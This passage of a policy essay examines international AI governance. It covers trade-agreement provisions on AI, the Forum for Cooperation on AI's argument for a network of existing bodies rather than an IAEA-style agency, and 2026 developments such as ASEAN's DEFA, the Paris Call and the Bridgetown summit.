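Meltzer described the main standards bodies as "industry-led," though governments and civil society also take part. Large companies can pay engineers to attend meetings for years, which a patients' group usually cannot afford. This imbalance matters more if a treaty gives the resulting standards legal weight. Woodall objected that digital trade rules came before governments had worked out how to regulate the technology, and the same objection applies here. Meltzer favored wider participation and insisted that the bodies should be open to all WTO members, but participants would still have to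 pay for staff and travel.

Meltzer responded to doubts about trade agreements mainly by arguing that much of the work had already begun. Standards bodies were writing AI standards, and the G7 was encouraging governments to use them, so trade agreements could add commitments without a new international organization.

Kushe and Mugdha go further, calling trade agreements the only currently viable way to harmonize AI regulation. They argue that a single member can block progress at the WTO and that the AI principles of the OECD and other bodies are not binding. Meltzer commented on an early draft of the WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), which makes a case for the WTO as a place where its 166 members can discuss and coordinate AI rules. The WTO can still play that role even if only smaller groups of countries are ready to make binding commitments.

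Kushe and Mugdha argue persuasively that trade agreements have institutions that AI governance otherwise lacks. They cite a WTO estimate that only 2 percent of regional trade and digital economy agreements had an explicit AI provision as of October 2025, and they describe most of the existing language as aspirational. They want deadlines for turning "shall endeavor" clauses into binding ones, with a standing committee to oversee compliance. But the governments that negotiate trade agreements are often the same ones that avoid binding AI rules elsewhere, and they can refuse to accept a deadline for the same reason.

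### What governments have signed since

One of the forums Meltzer relied on was the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, which he thought could move faster and in more detail than the G7. The council produced a joint plan for AI standards and risk measurement in December 2022 and a list of 65 AI terms in May 2023. Its ministers met in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, apparently for the last time, and the council seems to have lapsed after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. The United States and the EU also had no free trade agreement that could have made the council's work binding.

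Trade agreements continued to address AI and standards, mostly in cautious terms. The digital trade chapter of the 2025 India-UK agreement includes AI in its definition of emerging technology. In Australia's agreement with the United Arab Emirates, the two governments "recognise the role of international standards and conformity assessment procedures" in the digital economy (Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Chapter 12 Digital Trade*). This provision covers a subject close to Meltzer's but falls well short of the duty he proposed.

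DEPA has grown without becoming stricter on AI. According to *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)*, from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, South Korea joined in May 2024 and Costa Rica in September 2026. Eight more economies have applied, including China and Canada. Soft wording probably helps attract governments with such different approaches to AI.

The most important new agreement is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Meltzer said in a 2024 article for the Hinrich Foundation that it could support international cooperation on AI. The 11 members finished negotiating in May 2026, when ASEAN (2026) listed "emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence" among the subjects covered. They signed it in Manila on November 14. Cepeda (2026) reported in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*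 that it is legally binding and will enter into force 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027.

DEFA lets countries that are ready go ahead with a project while others join later. This suits a region with large differences in infrastructure and regulation, but a company's triage tool may still face different rules in neighboring countries. The strength of the AI provision is also unclear. The agreement's text was not public in mid-November, according to yam News' *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), and a binding treaty can still contain an AI article that only encourages governments to cooperate.

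China has its own digital agreement with the region. An upgrade to the China-ASEAN free trade agreement that covers the digital economy was due to enter into force on December 1, 2026, according to Pitlo (2026), in *ASEAN digital pact opens new space for China-ASEAN cooperation*. ASEAN's members will therefore work under both agreements, which makes them less likely to simply adopt the standards and codes the G7 favors.

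Australia and Singapore have also kept working together on AI, but outside their DEA. On November 24, 2026, their prime ministers signed a joint statement on developing AI and shaping its international governance, according to Xinhua's *Australia, Singapore to deepen cooperation on AI, essential supplies* (2026). The two governments had written one of the clauses that Meltzer hoped to strengthen six years earlier, but their next step was this political statement.

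## The Forum for Cooperation on AI and the case against a central body

Australia and Singapore also discuss AI less formally through the Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI), which Meltzer helped to found and lead. Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels have run the forum since 2019. Senior officials from the two countries meet counterparts from Canada, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with people from industry, civil society and universities. Through the forum, Meltzer and his colleagues developed their argument that a network of existing bodies would govern AI better than one international agency.

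### How the forum works

FCAI's dialogues follow the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. For some recent meetings, the organizers sent a briefing paper in advance and published an anonymous summary afterwards. They also turn ideas from the dialogues into longer reports. The rule lets officials speak more freely, but outsiders cannot trace an idea from a meeting to a government's decision.

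The forum held nine dialogues in its first 18 months, according to Brookings. Brookings' online record runs to Dialogue 29, on March 31, 2026, and the forum met again in April and July. In May 2024, participants discussed AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test advanced models, and FCAI's leaders weighed a network against a new international body. A dialogue in May 2025 covered the G7 framework through which AI companies report on their safety practices, and one that July covered "sovereign AI," or countries' efforts to control more of the AI they depend on.

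The record dates Dialogue 24 to November 15, 2025, but the dialogue almost certainly took place in 2024. Its entry sits between dialogues from October 2024 and February 2025, and describes the safety institutes' first meeting, held in San Francisco in November 2024, as still to come.

### The 2021 recommendations

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2021) set out why governments should cooperate on AI, what they should work on and how in the forum's first report, *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*. AI research needs data, computing power and talent on a scale that few countries have alone. Conflicting national rules can also force a developer to build several versions of the same model, which is hardest on small companies. If the rules were compatible, a company could combine a language model from Canada, video analysis from Japan and network analysis from France in one product. The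 authors also wanted cooperation for a political reason, so that democracies would offer an alternative to China's use of AI.

The Forum for Cooperation on AI proposed cooperation on regulation, technical standards and joint research, mostly through existing forums. It did not want identical rules everywhere, because countries differ in their laws and priorities. Governments have carried out some of its report's 15 recommendations, at least in part.

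The clearest success is a common definition of AI. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and the EU's AI Act uses very similar wording. The report also recommended a database of AI standards, and the UK opened its AI Standards Hub in 2022. Progress has been patchier on "redlines," uses of AI that governments would agree to prohibit. The EU has banned social scoring, which was the report's own example, but the seven governments have no joint list.

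The most ambitious recommendation was for large joint research projects, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN or the Human Genome Project. A follow-up paper, Brookings' *Global AI cooperation on the ground* (2022), suggested starting with climate monitoring and with privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people learn from data without exposing personal details. The United States and the EU agreed in January 2023 to do joint AI research in areas including climate forecasting and health, but nothing on the scale of CERN has followed.

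It is hard to credit FCAI with any of these steps. By the report's own account, work on a common definition was already partly underway, and the UK government had announced its plan for a standards hub a month before the report came out. Dialogue 16, in December 2022, reviewed progress on the recommendations, but the published summary does not give the results. Nadine Dorries, then the UK's digital secretary, called the report "excellent" at its launch, but that does not show that she changed any policy because of it.

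There seems to be no better evidence in public, such as a government document attributing a decision to the forum or an official's account of how a dialogue changed one. FCAI may still have influenced officials in ways that its confidentiality hides.

### Why not one agency?

Kerry, Meltzer, Renda and Andrew Wyckoff argued against a central body in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (February 2025). Wyckoff is a former head of the OECD's science and technology directorate.

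Part of their argument is that developers understand little about how their models work and were surprised by the models' skill at writing computer code. Other companies can also give a model new abilities after its release. An agency designed around the risks known today could therefore be looking for the wrong ones in a few years.

They also think AI raises too many kinds of problems for one organization to handle. They compare it with electricity, which had many uses but posed no immediate threat to national security, and with nuclear energy, which posed such a threat but had few uses. AI has many uses and also poses security risks. Dealing with biased hiring software requires different experts and governments than stopping someone from designing a bioweapon.

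The remaining problem is that rivalry between the major powers limits what any body that includes them all can do, as Meltzer had argued about the WTO. The authors concede that no broad agreement on military AI is possible until the United States and China agree.

The paper calls efforts to consolidate AI governance "premature," which suggests that a central body might make sense later. But it predicts that networks will remain the only form of international cooperation that can keep up with AI. If that is true, a central body may never make sense, and the paper does not say what would change this position.

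Their alternative borrows the internet's diversity, redundancy and resilience. Data can travel by many routes, so one broken cable rarely stops it. Similarly, if the G7 loses interest in AI, the OECD or a standards body can carry on. Some of this work will overlap, but Meltzer and his co-authors see the overlapping efforts as experiments, some of which will fail while others do better than expected.

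### Which body does what

The authors describe the G7 as an incubator, a small group of rich democracies that can start things quickly. In 2016 Japan proposed that the G7 study AI. The G7 passed the work to the OECD, whose 2019 principles became the basis for a declaration by the G20, a larger group that includes China. The G7's 2023 Code of Conduct spread in a similar way. 49 other governments joined a group that supports it, and the OECD built the reporting framework for companies.

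That framework is voluntary, and a company that reports nothing faces no penalty. Companies that take part describe how they find and manage risks, and the public can compare their answers. A hospital choosing between two suppliers could learn something from the comparison.

| Body | Main work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | Starts new initiatives | Its code is voluntary |
| OECD | Develops principles and definitions; runs the reporting framework | Cannot make companies report |
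| Safety institutes | Test advanced models and develop testing methods | Most have no power over companies |
| ISO/IEC and other standards bodies | Write technical standards | Standards bind only through laws or contracts |
| United Nations | Brings in every country; gathers scientific evidence | Members disagree about its powers |
| European Union | Makes binding law | The law covers only its own market |
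| Trade agreements | Can turn principles into commitments between governments | Few AI clauses are firm |

The safety institutes do the most technical work. They grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and a network of them began meeting in November 2024. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, published that fall, pointed out that the institutes were not regulators and that the network would need to agree on risk thresholds. At a follow-up summit in Seoul, 16 companies had promised not to release models that crossed "intolerable" risk thresholds, but each would set its own.

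The UN's main role in this scheme is to include countries that the smaller groups leave out, especially poorer ones that want access to AI. UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 to create a scientific panel and hold regular dialogues on AI governance. They did not adopt proposals for a UN-managed fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity or for a UN body to coordinate AI standards. When the FCAI paper appeared five months later, governments had already largely chosen the approach it recommended.

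### Where the internet comparison breaks down

Computer owners have a strong reason to follow the internet's protocols, because a computer that ignores them cannot communicate with the others. AI developers have no such reason to run safety tests, since skipping one does not cut a developer off from anything and may get its model to market before its rivals' models. Other members of a network can find out and complain, but more links between them will not make the developer run the test.

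Suppose hospitals in ten countries use diagnostic software built on the same foundational AI model, and a safety institute discovers that a simple trick makes the model reveal patient records. The institute can warn the other institutes within hours, and a standards committee can later write a test for the flaw. The network does both tasks well, and the warning would get through even if one institute had closed. But if the developer refuses to fix the model, each government has to act under its own laws, and some may have no suitable law.

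The paper also cites Metcalfe's law, which says that a network's value grows with roughly the square of its number of members, because *n* members can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. FCAI's seven governments make 21 pairs, and the UN's 193 members make 18,528. Having more pairs is a benefit when members are sharing warnings. But if each government writes its own AI rules, the same formula gives the number of pairs of rulebooks that a regulator might have to reconcile. With a single shared standard, seven governments would need only seven comparisons, one each, which is a good argument for centralizing at least some of the work.

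Two websites cannot share an address, so one organization, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), coordinates domain names worldwide. Kerry and his co-authors present ICANN as proof that a private body answerable to its users can last, but it is equally good evidence that a network sometimes needs one body for a particular job.

They also acknowledge that the internet's openness helped harmful information spread, and that engineers had to add security and privacy later. They accept that AI raises many more policy questions than domain names do, so governments need a larger role.

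### The nuclear model

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority for the most powerful AI projects, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The authority would inspect systems, restrict how developers use them and require audits. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also called for a body like the IAEA that year.

Governments declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and its inspectors check whether the declarations are true. If a government cheats, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council. The network has no inspector independent of both the AI developer and the developer's government, and an AI version of the IAEA would provide one.

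Kerry and colleagues reply that a large central structure would be slow and that tensions between the major powers would hold it back. This is a strong objection to putting all AI governance in a single body, but a weaker one to an agency that would inspect only the most advanced models and leave hiring software and medical devices to existing bodies. They also note that only a few countries and large companies could build such models, so the agency would have few places to inspect.

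Even a narrow agency would need the United States and China to let foreign inspectors into their leading laboratories. AI models are also easier to copy and hide than uranium. Supporters can answer that inspectors could count the specialized chips in the enormous data centers needed to train the largest models, but counting chips would not help inspectors find copies of models already trained.

Inspectors cannot force compliance either. The IAEA found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in 1992, but the country later expelled the inspectors and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An agency can report violations to other governments, but those governments decide how to respond.

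Large AI companies have an interest in avoiding inspections, and several of them gave money to Brookings. The 2025 paper discloses that Meta, Google and Microsoft were also donor members of CEPS. But OpenAI's founders had asked for such an agency, which would inspect their own company.

OpenAI has since moved closer to the network model, at least in public. In September 2026, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international standards, common measurements and shared incident reporting, with the United States in the lead. But according to Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of a report by The Information, Altman told staff in October that he still favored a regulator like the IAEA, and that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors in the meantime.

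A company in that position might accept a limit that also bound its rivals, but it has little reason to accept one alone. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, by late November, Altman and Brockman wanted AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards before each increase. Someone would still need to check that the laboratories kept to such an agreement.

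### Sovereignty and rival groups

In FCAI's next major report, *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, published in February, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined how far countries could go in building their own AI. They concluded that almost no country could control everything AI depends on, from minerals and chips to data and talent. They recommended "managed interdependence," in which a government identifies where it relies on others, finds alternative suppliers and insists on systems that work together. Meltzer contributed to the report while at Brookings but is not one of its authors.

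A few months later, the US government showed why countries worry about this when it told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Kerry (2026) warned that the cutoff would drive allies toward their own systems, and urged the government to work through the safety institute network instead. The 2021 report's first recommendation had been that governments consider international cooperation when they make AI policy, but years of dialogue with six friendly governments did not prevent the cutoff.

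FCAI's work since Meltzer left has dealt partly with the disorder that a network creates. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), a July account of a spring dialogue, discusses a draft report that sorts AI principles, laws and standards into layers. The number of layers grew from eight in 2020 to 15 in 2025. In the draft, an "anchor" is a document that others build on, and a "hook" is a document that connects to an anchor. The G7 reporting framework, for example, is an anchor for other risk management tools and a hook when a company uses it alongside the EU AI Act's transparency rules.

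Such a map could show a hospital's supplier that following one framework already satisfies most of another. Participants in the dialogue thought the growing number of rules was not a problem in itself, but some said reconciling them was hardest for small organizations and public bodies. They also worried that too much harmonization could lead governments to settle on the weakest rules they could all accept.

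The forum's account of the following summer gave less support to the network model. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) described several new groups with different sponsors. Twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The US-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, grew to 24 signatories. Several participants feared that the two groups would split AI governance into opposing camps. The 2025 paper described overlap between groups as a source of resilience, but overlap helps only if the groups talk to each other.

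The older bodies had mixed results. The G7 updated its reporting framework in May, but its leaders did not mention the process behind it in their statements at the June summit in Évian, France. In July, all 193 UN members met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. One FCAI participant thought the UN could best serve as the "conductor of an orchestra," coordinating existing institutions without writing new frameworks.

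### Paris and Bridgetown

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In the text, which Government.nl published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signers commit to a common framework for evaluating advanced models. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results and share warnings about serious incidents. They want to build on existing bodies, including the safety institute network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

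The declaration is close to what the 2025 paper recommended, and it shows that a coalition of governments and companies can agree without waiting for everyone. But its commitments are predictably weak, with developers promising to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk." *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth.

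Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies among the signers. The Dutch government's page lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The absence of the two governments matters because their countries have about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN scientific panel's first report.

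Two weeks later, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight," according to an Al Jazeera article that Dominican Republic Post reposted as *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). The article added that international regulation still looked distant because of the race between the United States and China. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that governments should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted them to use the UN's existing dialogue and scientific panel for this.

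Neither article mentions a new agency like the IAEA. Guterres seems to have moved some way toward the network model since 2023, but he still wants independent oversight, which the network cannot yet provide. His term ends in December 2026, so a successor will have to do the work. The Global Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, about six months before his deadline.
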